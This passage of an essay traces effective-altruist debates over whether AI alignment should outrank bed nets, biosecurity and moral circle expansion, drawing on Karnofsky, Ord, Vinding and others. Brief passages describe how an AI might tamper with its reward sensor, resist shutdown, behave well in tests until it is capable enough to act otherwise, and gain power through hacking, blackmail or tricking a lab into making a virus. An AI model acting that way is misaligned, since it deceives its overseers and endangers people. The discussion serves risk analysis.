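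In the bottom row, rushing helps when the yearly risk is 1%, despite the extra danger from AI, but does slight harm when it is 0.1%, so speed is a separate question. Bostrom's later view was close to the low-risk case. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on the book, he judged the state risks of waiting for AI to be low relative to the step risk from AI itself. This was a big reason he thought fast progress in computer hardware was broadly undesirable. He also feared that a race between rival projects would reduce their investment in safety.

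In the same reading group, Kenzi Amodei objected that the "Great Filter" might undermine Bostrom's low estimate of state risks. The Great Filter is whatever explains why we see no other civilizations spread across the stars. If the explanation is that civilizations at about our stage usually destroy themselves, the years before AI may be much more dangerous than they look. But the obstacle could equally lie far in our past, for instance in the origin of life.

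Such estimates had misled people before. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post on the EA Forum, collects early examples. ("Grey goo" is a mass of self-copying machines that might consume the Earth after a nanotechnology accident.) In 1999 Yudkowsky gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of surviving, expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, and said that this was why he was not "picky" about what kind of superintelligence came first. In 2000 the Singularity Institute guessed that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Neither the war nor the AI had arrived by those dates. By 2008 Yudkowsky had changed his position and argued that the first AI had to be Friendly. As his earlier position shows, overestimating state risks makes almost any gamble on AI look better than waiting.

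The satirist calculates that if the future could hold 10⁵² lives, a one-in-10⁴⁰ chance of saving it is worth a trillion lives in expectation. At GiveWell's figure of about $3,000 to save a life, that would justify spending $3 quadrillion on a rush to build friendly AI. This is a fair joke about expected-value reasoning with made-up probabilities, but it doesn't apply to the argument for solving alignment first, which works with ordinary probabilities and without any estimate of future lives.

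People who care mainly about the present generation have another reason to want AI soon. Most people now alive will die within the next century unless technology prevents it, and Bostrom thought a superintelligence could give people indefinite lifespans. To those focused on the present generation, death from old age and disease is a very large state risk. They might accept a higher chance of catastrophe from AI to get it sooner, whereas someone thinking about all future generations would prefer to wait until AI was safer.

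### Hoang's ranking and its exceptions

Lê Nguyên Hoang, then a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, used these ideas to rank causes. In *A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment* (2018), he argued that alignment may have become the most valuable cause to work on, apart from a few short-term existential risks, such as those from biology and war. He reasoned that a human-level AI would be more effective than people at solving any problem, so an aligned one would do better at everything people care about. His list included poverty, hunger, disease, existential risks, biodiversity, animal suffering, injustice, discrimination and privacy.

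The exceptions make sense if these are risks that might strike before AI can help. A pandemic could kill people, or a war could destroy civilization, before anyone finishes building an aligned AI. How far the exceptions extend depends on when one expects AI. If the other risks total 1% a year, the chance that one strikes is about 10% over ten years and 26% over thirty. Hoang first proposed at least a 1% chance of human-level AI by 2025, and then argued for at least 10%, based on a survey of AI researchers and their past errors. The survey defined human-level AI as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. No such machines existed by 2025, which was the likelier outcome even at a 10% chance.

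Hoang also thought that alignment would be useful without human-level AI. A system that understood human preferences could identify the most pressing problems and help philanthropists allocate their money, which he said would essentially achieve the purpose of effective altruism. YouTube's recommendations could encourage people to think critically instead of keeping them watching. These benefits could come years earlier than anything Bostrom had in mind, but they are much more modest. A better recommendation system might raise awareness of climate change, but that alone would not solve the problem.

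The later parts of his paper make some items on the list look doubtful. Hoang wrote that human preferences are diverse and may never converge. He cited Arrow's theorem, which proves that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a few reasonable conditions unless one person decides everything. He therefore recommended aiming for goals "good enough" to avoid catastrophes such as the destruction of the world or major discrimination. An AI with such goals might well cure diseases, since nearly everyone wants that. But people disagree about what justice requires and how much animals matter, and greater intelligence would not settle whose answer the AI should adopt. Bostrom, who had been more hopeful, suggested asking a superintelligence what we would have wanted after long and careful thought, but this settles a dispute only if the people on each side would have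 come to agree.

### What followed for bed nets and biosecurity

Even if aligned AI would eventually solve the other problems, bed nets are no less useful this year. An AI that arrives in 30 years cannot help a child who dies of malaria tomorrow, but a two-year-old saved by a net now would be 32 when it arrived. If the AI then gave people very long lives, as Bostrom hoped, saving that child would be worth more than donors usually assume.

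If the problem-solver argument is right, work that pays off slowly is worth less. A programme to develop a malaria vaccine, for example, might save the same number of lives each year from year 20 to year 60. If aligned AI were certain to end malaria in year 30, only ten of those 40 years would count, and the programme would have a quarter of its apparent value. If the chance were 50%, it would keep about five-eighths. A donor who accepted the argument would therefore move money from slow global health projects to fast ones, such as bed nets, as well as to alignment. The donor would need further premises to conclude that alignment is better than bed nets, about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and how much a donation could reduce that chance.

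Bostrom and Yudkowsky did not make that comparison in the texts that started the argument. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) wrote that a Friendly AI might "not only avert catastrophe" but also do enormous good. But they listed the comparison of AI risk with the risks from nuclear weapons, biotechnology and objects that might hit the Earth as a question for researchers to investigate. Hoang did draw the conclusion in print, because he included poverty and disease in his list of problems for an aligned AI and did not make them exceptions. He hedged it with "may be" and "perhaps".

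Others put it more bluntly. In April 2011 the mathematician John Baez discussed how he could best help the world, and stayed with his Azimuth Project, which concerned environmental problems. *What To Do*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, took this to mean that he ranked the project above working on Friendly AI or donating to it. The post suggested that Baez and others who understood the arguments but ignored them, or dismissed the work as infeasible, were rationalizing. That was unfair to the people who thought it infeasible, because the enormous benefits of Friendly AI would be no reason to fund it if nobody could yet do useful work on it. Muehlhauser later listed much the same doubt among the things that might defeat his own argument.

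The argument lowers the value of biosecurity institutions meant to protect people in 2100, if AI is likely to have taken over that job by then. But it raises the value of preventing a catastrophic pandemic in the next few decades, because such a pandemic would also deprive humanity of everything an aligned AI might have done afterwards. On this argument, someone who expected AI in 30 years and put the risk from engineered pandemics alone at 1% a year would have good reason to work on biosecurity first.

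## The view that AI is one top cause among several

Many effective altruists ranked AI near the top without thinking that the value of all other work depended on it. Holden Karnofsky is the main example because he helped decide how a very large funder spent its money, and because he publicly changed his mind and explained why. He began by turning down the Singularity Institute.

### Karnofsky's objections in 2012

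In May 2012 Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate it, and now that GiveWell Labs was open to any cause, he could no longer answer that the institute was out of scope. He considered reducing the risk of human extinction a fairly promising field for philanthropy, but he doubted the institute's plan and its ability to carry it out.

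Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the institute had built a vastly superhuman AI with goals it believed were Friendly. In this scenario, the institute also believed it had an airtight argument that the AI was safe, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He estimated a greater than 90% chance that switching on this AI would still end as badly as switching on an unfriendly one.

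His main reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where researchers prove a system secure and later find a mistake in the proof or in their definition of "secure". He added that an AI might have the right goals but a false picture of the world. By the institute's own arguments, a small error of any of these kinds could be catastrophic.

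Karnofsky then proposed a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. An "agent" would do the same calculation and then drive the car. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software could run as a tool, and that even a vastly superhuman AI could list its options and scores for people to read without acting on them. He argued that such an AI would have no motive to deceive anyone because it would have no goal to achieve. It might also help so much in working out how to build a safe agent that all earlier work on the theory of Friendly AI would become moot. He thought the institute seemed to assume that any advanced AI must be an agent, and so seemed to be encouraging the more dangerous approach.

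Karnofsky also estimated a chance of over 90% that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would end up seeming nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. For example, specialized AI might first change the world beyond recognition, or programmers might find that making a system intelligent and making it helpful were the same task. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

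He also criticized the organization for having few impressive endorsements or achievements, and for losing $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080. Some supporters told him that none of this mattered, because with so much at stake even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. Karnofsky rejected this as a form of Pascal's mugging, and noted that the institute's most prominent people rejected it too. He suggested that donors set on reducing existential risk put their money aside in a fund until better organizations appeared.

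### The replies from Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky

Luke Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, conceded many of the complaints about the institute's past management. He agreed that Friendly AI was extremely hard, but pointed out that this was a reason to prefer another approach only if it was safer. Most of the dispute was therefore about tool AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that tools were not much safer than agents, because a powerful tool could go wrong in many ways that its designers would not notice. Someone would still have to work out how a given mathematical design would affect the things people value, and the institute wanted to train experts to do that. One commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that a tool could do harm because much of the benefit of a very capable system would come from plans too complicated for its users to understand. Carrying out such a plan on trust would not be much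 safer than letting the machine do it.

Muehlhauser also argued that people would not stop at building tools, because agents are more powerful and the incentives to build them are strong. Even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh could build an agent. Another commenter, a systems administrator, said he routinely turned tools into agents on a small scale. He would write a program to answer a question, and once it answered reliably, he would let it act without asking him.

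Karnofsky had expected the point about incentives. He thought that a programmer reckless enough to release an agent to win a race would be unlikely to apply a theory of Friendliness, so the world would instead need security measures against such people. His argument holds for reckless programmers, but a careful team might also build an agent under pressure from rivals, and that team would want the theory.

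Muehlhauser answered the charge that the institute's research would soon be obsolete by saying that it was not committing itself to one design decades ahead. It wanted a standing team of experts who could judge which research would still matter as the technology changed. That makes the plan more plausible, but it also makes the team's success harder for a donor to judge. Muehlhauser saw problems with Karnofsky's case against donating on a tiny chance of success, but he did not rest his own case on such a chance. He wrote that some of the institute's leading figures, including Yudkowsky, did not use such arguments, and that the institute argued its chance of a large effect was not tiny. He and Karnofsky therefore disagreed about how likely the work was to help, and neither relied on the size of the stakes alone.

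### What changed his mind

In September 2016, Karnofsky described his change of view in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that every important topic has a community of experts somewhere. Hardly any experts endorsed the Singularity Institute, so he had inferred that they knew of strong arguments against it and were not bothering to state them. His best guess was that those arguments were about tools and agents.

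After Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. He got a better test when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was published in 2014. He had skimmed the book beforehand and thought its message was very similar to what MIRI had argued for years, so he would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or pan it. Instead it drew a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem". The criticisms Karnofsky read did not convince him, and none of the researchers used his distinction between tools and agents. After hearing reports from a conference on AI risk in early 2015, he became convinced that the hidden counterarguments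 he had imagined did not exist.

Developments in AI had also weakened Karnofsky's case for tools. He now thought that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to act in whatever way earns the most reward, might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. The tool he described in 2012 was supposed to show its reasoning, but deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, made it extremely hard to see how a system had reached its answer. He still saw some potential in tools, but less than before.

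Much of this evidence only removed an objection. If AI researchers had mostly not thought about the risk, their silence was not evidence either way. Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the question than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. He therefore depended on people who already believed the risk was serious. He acknowledged the danger of an "echo chamber" and mentioned that he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, though he thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part.

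### Open Philanthropy's case in 2016

Open Philanthropy built its case around "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* introduced the term at the start of May 2016. Soon afterwards, his *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* announced that the organization was placing a bigger bet on AI that year than on any other cause. The bet was mainly senior staff time, which was scarcer than money.

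He put the chance of transformative AI within the next 20 years at 10% or more. He called that estimate moderately robust, and an estimate of at least 1% highly robust. He also found it quite plausible that such AI was more than a century away. He thought a philanthropist should treat 20 years as urgent because new fields of research grow slowly. If he had considered the chance negligible over that period, he would still have worked on AI, but as a lower priority.

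Karnofsky expected the effects of AI to be good on the whole, with better medical diagnosis and fewer road deaths among the early benefits. He worried about two kinds of catastrophe. Terrorists or authoritarian governments might misuse technologies that AI had helped to invent, or a highly capable system might pursue a goal that its designers had specified badly. By 2016 he had come to support the cause, but his rough impression was that the overall likelihood of a globally catastrophic accident was not high, since people would take precautions. His 2012 figure of over 90% was higher partly because it assumed that somebody had already released an all-powerful agent without experimenting first.

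He assessed AI risk on the usual three factors of importance, neglectedness and tractability. Even a modest probability of catastrophe could make the cause extremely important, because the gap between the best and worst outcomes was so wide. The cause was neglected, since few researchers or funders worked on reducing the risks. Tractability had long been his biggest reservation, because he had thought AI would change so much before it became transformative that early technical work would be useless. But if there was a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, the methods of 2016 might still be relevant when it came, and he had learned of problems that researchers could start on.

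One of these problems concerns the reward signal in reinforcement learning. A program that learns to play a video game treats the score as its reward, and it can raise the score only by playing well. A more capable system with access to the wider world might tamper with the sensor that reports its reward, set the reward to its maximum, and then avoid being shut down or repaired. It might behave well in every test until it was capable enough to do this. Karnofsky thought that researchers could already try to design systems that pursued the actual goal, and that even if their designs failed, the field would gain people who understood the problem.

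Karnofsky tried to check his view with outsiders. Open Philanthropy asked to speak with 35 AI researchers, making a particular effort to find skeptics, and spoke to 25. It met fewer strong skeptics than it had expected, and most of the researchers with opinions were broadly supportive. But most had not spent much time on the subject, and a few prominent researchers who might have been highly skeptical declined to talk. Karnofsky thought there was "much room for debate" about the decision. He also feared that publicity about the risks could lead to premature regulation of a technology that was so far doing good.

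### The "Most Important Century"

In 2021 Karnofsky made a larger claim in a series of posts, "The Most Important Century," on his blog, Cold Takes. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna do most of their giving, said he aimed to explain part of the worldview behind the grants of Open Philanthropy's longtermist team. He also hoped to persuade more people to join the work.

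Karnofsky argued that the 21st century could be the most important ever. He focused on AI that could automate the work of scientists and engineers. More researchers produce more inventions, and if the researchers are software, some of those inventions will be cheaper computers that can run more researchers. Many centuries of progress might then take decades or less. That progress might include a civilization that spreads through space and stays much the same for billions of years, with values that people chose, well or badly, in this century.

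He estimated that there was more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about a 50% chance by 2060 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100. He had also made a forecast for 2036 in 2016, and five years later he gave at least the same chance. His estimates for 2060 and 2100 were bolder, since they implied that children alive in 2021 would more likely than not see the change.

If those forecasts are right, the series comes close to the pass-through argument. But Karnofsky ended it with a "call to vigilance" rather than a call to action. He thought people understood the situation too poorly to know which actions would help, and that some well-meant actions could do harm. He advised most readers to watch for chances to be useful and put themselves in a position to take them.

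### Why not put everything into AI?

Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) set out Open Philanthropy's reasons for supporting several causes. In it, a "worldview" is a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. One worldview favours proven ways of helping the global poor, another helping farm animals, and another reducing global catastrophic risks, including those from AI. Worldview diversification means putting substantial resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible.

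Karnofsky first gave the case against dividing money among causes. At the time, GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation prevented the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Campaigns for cage-free eggs seemed to buy the equivalent of a year of a hen's life for about a cent. If a hen's year matters as much as a person's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar, but they do no good if hens don't matter. The two options would be roughly equal only by coincidence. A funder who wants only the highest expected value might therefore put all its money into its best guess.

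His first answer was that returns diminish. In a field such as AI risk, he thought, tens of millions of dollars a year would pay for the best opportunities, and beyond that point ten times as much money might do only twice as much good. Suppose a funder has $100 million and ten causes, and the first $10 million does 5 units of good in the best cause but 1 unit in each of the other nine. Spending it all on the best cause then does 2 × 5 = 10 units of good, while spending $10 million on each cause does 5 + 9 = 14.

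An even split is not the best available. If ten times the money always does twice the good, whatever the starting point, then:

> good done by a cause = value of its first $10 million × (spending ÷ $10 million)^0.3

The exponent is about 0.3 because 10^0.3 is about 2. The table applies this formula to Karnofsky's example and to a case in which the best cause is 100 times as good as the others.

| How the funder spends $100 million | Units of good if the best cause is 5 times as good | Units of good if it is 100 times as good |
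|---|---|---|
| All on the best cause | 10 | 200 |
| $10 million on each cause | 14 | 109 |
| $53 million on the best cause, the rest shared equally | 15.7 | 173 |

If the best cause is five times as good as the others, it should ideally get a little over half the money. If it is 100 times as good, it should get about 99%. Concentrating the money on the best cause beats an even split once that cause is more than nine times as good as the others. Diminishing returns therefore justify spreading money only among causes of roughly similar value, as Karnofsky acknowledged. Some longtermists told him that the far future should come first even if there was a 99% chance that the arguments for it were misguided. He could not prove them wrong with this calculation, but he doubted such estimates enough to treat the plausible worldviews as "in the same ballpark".

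Moral uncertainty gave him another reason. If two worldviews disagree about what matters, there may be no common unit for comparing them. Karnofsky suggested thinking of them as people with different values who must agree on how to spend a fortune before they know which of them will receive it. Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification* compares them to friends who buy lottery tickets and promise that whoever wins will spend something on what each of them wants. If ten friends agree to split the prize equally among their causes, and ten times the money does only twice the good, then the winner's cause gets a tenth of the prize but half the good that the whole prize would have done. The other nine causes each get the same instead of nothing, so each friend has reason to accept the deal in advance.

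Karnofsky also wanted to keep his options open. A funder that hires staff and builds up organizations in several fields can expand any of them quickly if its views change. He expected that they might, and his own history is evidence for this. A funder that had acted wholly on his best guess in 2012 would have done nothing about AI, and would have had to start from scratch when he changed his mind. Working in many fields also makes it easier to judge a funder that takes long shots, because a funder that backs only one long shot may fail through bad luck and never learn whether its reasoning was sound.

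In its 2018 update on how it chose causes, Open Philanthropy expected to recommend that at least 50% of its available money go to longtermist giving. It planned to set aside about 10% for straightforward charity, such as GiveWell's recommendations. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* describes the method as putting money into "buckets" and imagining that each belongs to a person with different values, who spends it on whatever does the most good by those values. AI had to compete with biosecurity and other longtermist work for money, but not with bed nets.

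Karnofsky did not think worldview diversification made sense for someone giving $100 a year, or even $100,000, because such sums are too small to use up the best opportunities in a field. People choosing careers had a separate reason to spread across fields. 80,000 Hours advises readers to consider personal fit, meaning how well they are likely to do in a particular job, as well as how pressing the problem is. Someone with a gift for epidemiology and none for computer science might do far more good working on pandemics, even if she was sure that AI was the bigger problem. The movement could then cover many fields while each member worked on only one.

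### Ord's ranking of the risks

Toby Ord gave the best-known version of this position in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated the chance that each of several dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years. His main figures were:

| Danger | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
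| Other dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| All existential risks together | 1 in 6 |

The figures for nuclear war and climate change are low because Ord counted only outcomes from which humanity could never recover. He warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, he started from about a one in two chance that it would outperform people at almost every task within the century, which he took to be the overall view of experts. His figure of one in ten then implies roughly a one in five chance that such AI, once built, would lead to catastrophe. The one in five figure is a judgement, since there is no record of similar events from which to calculate it.

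AI accounts for more than half of Ord's total, but if it posed no danger, his other estimates would still add up to a risk of about 9%. Proponents of the problem-solver argument would reply that aligned AI would remove much of that 9%. Ord still recommended work on all the major risks, from asteroids to nuclear weapons. He wanted governments to raise the annual budget of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, from $1.4 million to $80 million, to match that of the Chemical Weapons Convention. He estimated that engineered pandemics are a third as dangerous as AI, so money spent on them does more good if it removes more than three times as large a share of the pandemic risk as it would of the AI risk. This seemed plausible because the treaty's budget was so small.

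### The case for more concentration

Some effective altruists thought that a funder who spread its money this way was giving up too much. *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas*, a post on the EA Forum, considers a donor who values the far future but is unsure whether anyone can reduce the risk of extinction. Such a donor might give some of the money to criminal justice reform to be sure of achieving something. The post argues that this makes no sense for a donor trying to do the most good in expectation. That donor should fund the better cause until its returns fall to the level of the other's. Karnofsky agreed that a philanthropist should not fear doing no good, but he trusted the estimates used to identify the better cause less than the post did.

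The disagreement became more public in 2022, when MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*. The book introduced longtermism to a wide audience and discussed AI alongside pandemics, war and technological stagnation. Piper's review, also titled *What We Owe The Future*, presented MacAskill's views as eccentric even within his own movement.

The forecaster Eli Lifland's *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022) agreed that future people matter morally, but argued that MacAskill underestimated the risk of misaligned AI taking over, overestimated the risk from stagnation, and was not clear enough about which problems longtermists should put first. MacAskill had put the chance of such a takeover this century at around 3% in an endnote. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such a takeover by 2100 at 25%, in estimates Lifland summarized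 the same year.

If the value of work on AI rises in proportion to the risk, a gap of that size could determine how a funder should spend its money. In the example with ten causes, the best cause was five times as good as the others and deserved a little over half the budget. If its value were eight times as high, the same formula would give it about 96%. A funder could accept everything Karnofsky wrote about diminishing returns and still put nearly its whole budget into AI if it used Samotsvety's figure instead of MacAskill's.

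Lifland also worried that people who joined the movement because of the book would feel "bait-and-switched" when they spoke to 80,000 Hours or a university group and found that most people there ranked AI as the biggest longtermist priority, many by a large margin. He thought *The Precipice* was a substantially better introduction for talented students who might go on to work on these problems.

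## Longtermists who doubted the case for AI

Lifland thought longtermists were giving AI too little weight. Other longtermists thought the arguments for putting AI first were weaker than they looked. Magnus Vinding, a writer who wants above all to reduce suffering, doubted that the kind of AI Gloor had described would ever exist. Jacy Reese Anthis and Eze Paez wanted altruists to widen the range of beings people care about. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at FHI, agreed that AI would transform the world but asked what anyone could usefully do about it so early.

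### Vinding on intelligence and takeoff

Gloor had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Vinding argued that Gloor then kept switching to a narrower meaning, the mental abilities that an IQ test or a game of chess measures. In Vinding's view, if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would drive no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. People could try to improve the machines, but most already reach 15 to 40 percent of the efficiency that physics allows, so nobody could double their efficiency more than a couple of times. Vinding added that computing power had grown exponentially for decades while economic growth had stayed fairly steady or even slowed a little.

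The distinction matters because Gloor thought AI might take off by improving itself. An AI as capable as its designers could improve its own design, the improved version could do the same, and within a year the system might far surpass people. Vinding replied that this loop already exists, since engineers use their best computers and software to design the next ones, and that the result is gradual progress.

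Vinding illustrated this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi in less than a day each, but only after decades of work on hardware and algorithms. He asked how much sooner the hardware would have been ready if a team of superhuman researchers had worked on it. Somebody would still have had to mine and ship the materials and assemble the machines, and he thought the work would have gone nowhere near twice as fast. The leap in ability was also smaller than it sounded, since AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 of 100 chess games against an older program, Stockfish.

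A defender of Gloor can answer that people still do the hardest parts of the research today, and that an AI able to replace them would speed it up. Improving software also requires no mining or shipping. Vinding thought that human researchers were rarely the main constraint, since computers often run simulations at full capacity while the researchers sleep, but he was judging the research of his time.

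An AI might also become dangerous without better engines. Gloor's essay lists ways a superintelligent AI could gain power, including hacking, blackmail, influencing public opinion and tricking a laboratory into making a deadly virus. All of them rely mainly on the mental abilities that Vinding wanted to separate from the ability to achieve goals. Vinding replied that people and other programs could use the same methods, and asked why one system should be so much better at them than everyone else.

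Vinding's answer drew on chess ratings. A beginner is rated at about 800 and the best human player has reached 2882, while estimates put perfect play at around 3600. The best human is therefore much closer to perfection than to the beginner, and Vinding thought the same might be true of many other skills, especially dealing with people. However, under the rating formula, a player rated 700 points higher than an opponent can expect to score about 98% of the available game points. An AI with a similar lead in persuasion or strategy would usually win, even if people were close to the theoretical limit.

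### From "AI will dominate" to "work on AI now"

Vinding also thought that Gloor moved between two claims. The first was that something other than biological humans will eventually control the future. Vinding found this very plausible, but thought that advice to influence such a future hardly differed from advice to influence the long-term future in general. The second was that one or a few systems will take over and preserve the goals they started with. This would support work on AI safety, but Vinding considered it extremely unlikely. When Gloor pointed out that smarter-than-human AI breaks no law of nature, Vinding replied that a Bugatti in the Stone Age would not have broken one either.

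Gloor had imagined a company that tells a superintelligent AI to minimize spam, and the AI decides to kill everyone who might send any. Vinding thought this got the difficulty backwards, because it assumed that building a machine able to conquer the world would be easier than getting it to do what its makers wanted. All the versions of DeepMind's Go program had the right goal, and the hard part was making them better at it. The example favours Vinding, though, because Go has a simple definition of winning, and nobody can write an equivalent one for running an economy or looking after people.

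Vinding saw no reason to concentrate on AI that had escaped human control, even if Gloor was right about the danger of vast suffering in space. People with advanced tools could also settle other planets, fight wars there and run simulations full of suffering minds. He thought human-led expansion was more likely and could go just as badly, for instance if the United States and China took their rivalry beyond Earth.

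To show how much he and Gloor disagreed, Vinding broke Gloor's argument into eight steps, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones held, and multiplied the probabilities. He said the individual figures were more or less random, though their general range reflected what he thought he and Gloor each believed.

| Probability given to each of the eight steps | Probability that all eight hold |
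|---|---|
| Between 93% and 99% (Vinding's guess at Gloor's view) | 77% |
| 75% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| Between 1% and 40% (Vinding's own view) | about 1 in 25 million |

The table shows how quickly confidence falls when an argument has many steps. But multiplying the probabilities is correct only if every step is necessary. Vinding gave one of the eight steps a probability of 1%, so if things could go wrong without it, his final figure should be 100 times as high. Gloor had allowed for several AI systems acting together, which makes a takeover by one machine less essential than Vinding supposed.

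Vinding concluded that even a 10% probability would not justify letting Gloor's scenarios dominate all others. Ord later gave the same figure for unaligned AI but still recommended work on the other risks. Vinding might have accepted a similar position, since he granted that Gloor's scenarios deserved some priority, perhaps a significant amount, but objected to giving them more than everything else.

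He wanted altruists to do more research into what to prioritize, and to promote concern for suffering. Christianity, Islam, liberalism and communism had shaped history no less than new technologies, he wrote, and influencing people's ideas might be the best way to affect how they use technology. He also noted that many prominent people in AI safety wanted humanity to survive and stay in control. An altruist who cared mainly about suffering therefore had less reason to adopt their priorities.

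### Whose values an aligned AI would follow

Vinding expected the economy to produce AI that took account of what people want, because its makers would work hard to ensure this. He saw a much greater risk that the AI would serve only people and share their indifference to other animals. On this view, successful alignment could preserve the moral faults of whoever the AI was aligned with. For example, an AI that faithfully served a society with factory farms might run the farms more efficiently.

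This worry supports "moral circle expansion", which means getting a society to give moral weight to beings it had ignored or undervalued. In *Moral circle expansion*, Anthis and Paez (2021) argued that altruists should prioritize it to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. They wanted the circle ideally to include all sentient beings, meaning those that can have good or bad experiences. Their ethical case assumes that every sentient being matters at least to some extent, though not necessarily equally, and that people currently consider the interests of only some of them.

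This cause is similar to alignment in scale, one of the movement's three factors for comparing causes, since both could affect nearly everyone who will ever live. Anthis and Paez count about 8 billion people today, over 100 billion domestic animals and more than a quintillion insects and other tiny wild animals. If humanity spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the huge group of galaxies that includes our own, the human population alone could reach 10³⁸. The number of sentient beings could be even higher, because simpler minds would need less energy.

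The paper argues that animals' interests are neglected because most people do little to act on them. About 87% of American adults agree that farmed animals can feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do, yet around 99% of US farmed animals live on factory farms. These figures describe public behaviour rather than charitable spending, so they do not show how much an extra dollar would achieve. They may even be evidence against tractability, since most people already believe that farmed animals suffer, but the share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at about 5 or 6% since 1999.

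Anthis and Paez draw their evidence for tractability from history. They suggest that moral concern for a group first helps that group and then makes it easier for people to care about others. William Wilberforce, who campaigned against the slave trade, also helped to found Britain's main society against cruelty to animals. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 even though it had been highly profitable in the preceding years, which suggests that moral argument mattered more than economics. More recently, scientists largely dismissed Donald Griffin when he wrote about animal awareness in 1981, even though he was famous for discovering how bats navigate by echo. But in 2012 a group of prominent neuroscientists declared that humans are not the only animals with the brain structures that produce consciousness.

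These cases show that moral argument can win against powerful interests, and that people who care about one excluded group often care about another. They are weaker evidence that success for one group leads to success for the next. Anthis and Paez acknowledge that growing wealth might explain much of the progress and historical causes are hard to separate.

They also report two objections from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued in 2013 that changing long-term social values should not be a priority. The first is that people's values change as they reflect, so a campaign might persuade them of something they would later have rejected or would have come to believe anyway. The second is that competition between values may be zero-sum. If one donor pays to promote concern for animals and another pays to promote the opposite, their efforts cancel out, whereas almost everyone would gain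 from an AI that did not kill them. The first objection is weaker if an AI locks in people's values before they have had time to reflect, but the second would still apply.

As Gloor had noted, efforts of this kind also depend on alignment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a future run by aligned AI is worth 100 if people's moral circle is wide and −50 if it is narrow. Suppose also that a misaligned AI would fill space with machines that feel nothing, which is worth 0, and that the chance of alignment is 50%.

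| Chance that the moral circle is wide | Gain from one more percentage point of alignment | Gain from one more percentage point of a wide circle |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.05 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.85 | 0.75 |

If both kinds of progress cost the same, a donor who trusts people to become kinder should prefer alignment. A more pessimistic donor should work on widening the moral circle, and if the chance of a wide circle is 30%, making alignment more likely does slight harm on average. But if the chance of alignment were only 10%, each percentage point added to the chance of a wide circle would raise the expected value by just 0.15.

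This gives another reason to doubt Muehlhauser's premise that Friendly AI research is the most promising way to influence superintelligence. The premise depends on some assurance about the values an AI would be friendly to.

An altruist who chooses moral circle expansion still has to decide what kind. *The hidden complexity of "moral circles"* points out that the term is very ambiguous and that some kinds of expansion could be much higher priority than others. A campaign might change people's stated views but not their behavior, or win better treatment for hens without making anyone care about digital minds. If most future minds are digital, failing to build concern for them would matter more in the long run than failing to change behavior.

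### Importance and leverage

In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at the movement's 2018 conference in London, Garfinkel (2018) set out an argument that he thought many people found intuitive. The argument was that the future matters most, technology will make it very different from the present, and AI is likely to cause some of the largest changes, so altruists should work on AI. He found the premises convincing but did not think the conclusion followed.

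Garfinkel said that leverage was what mattered from a longtermist point of view. A person has leverage over something if it could go one way or the other and would then stay that way far into the future, and if the person can foresee which way would be good. He asked his audience to imagine an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industry to turn out well for people today. The Industrial Revolution was enormously important, but it is not clear that the Englishman could have done much about it. The same goes for early users of the wheel, steel or electricity.

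Beckstead's five-step version of the pass-through argument has the same gap at its third step. Garfinkel's historical examples suggest that this gap is often wide. Garfinkel then looked at three ways people might still have leverage over AI.

The first was instability. Countries might compete over AI, and new weapons or shifts in power might make a war between great powers more likely. Garfinkel found this plausible and said it deserved much more research, but he did not know how worried to be. He admitted that it sounded callous, but added that even a war that was mid-sized by historical standards might not affect the very long-term future.

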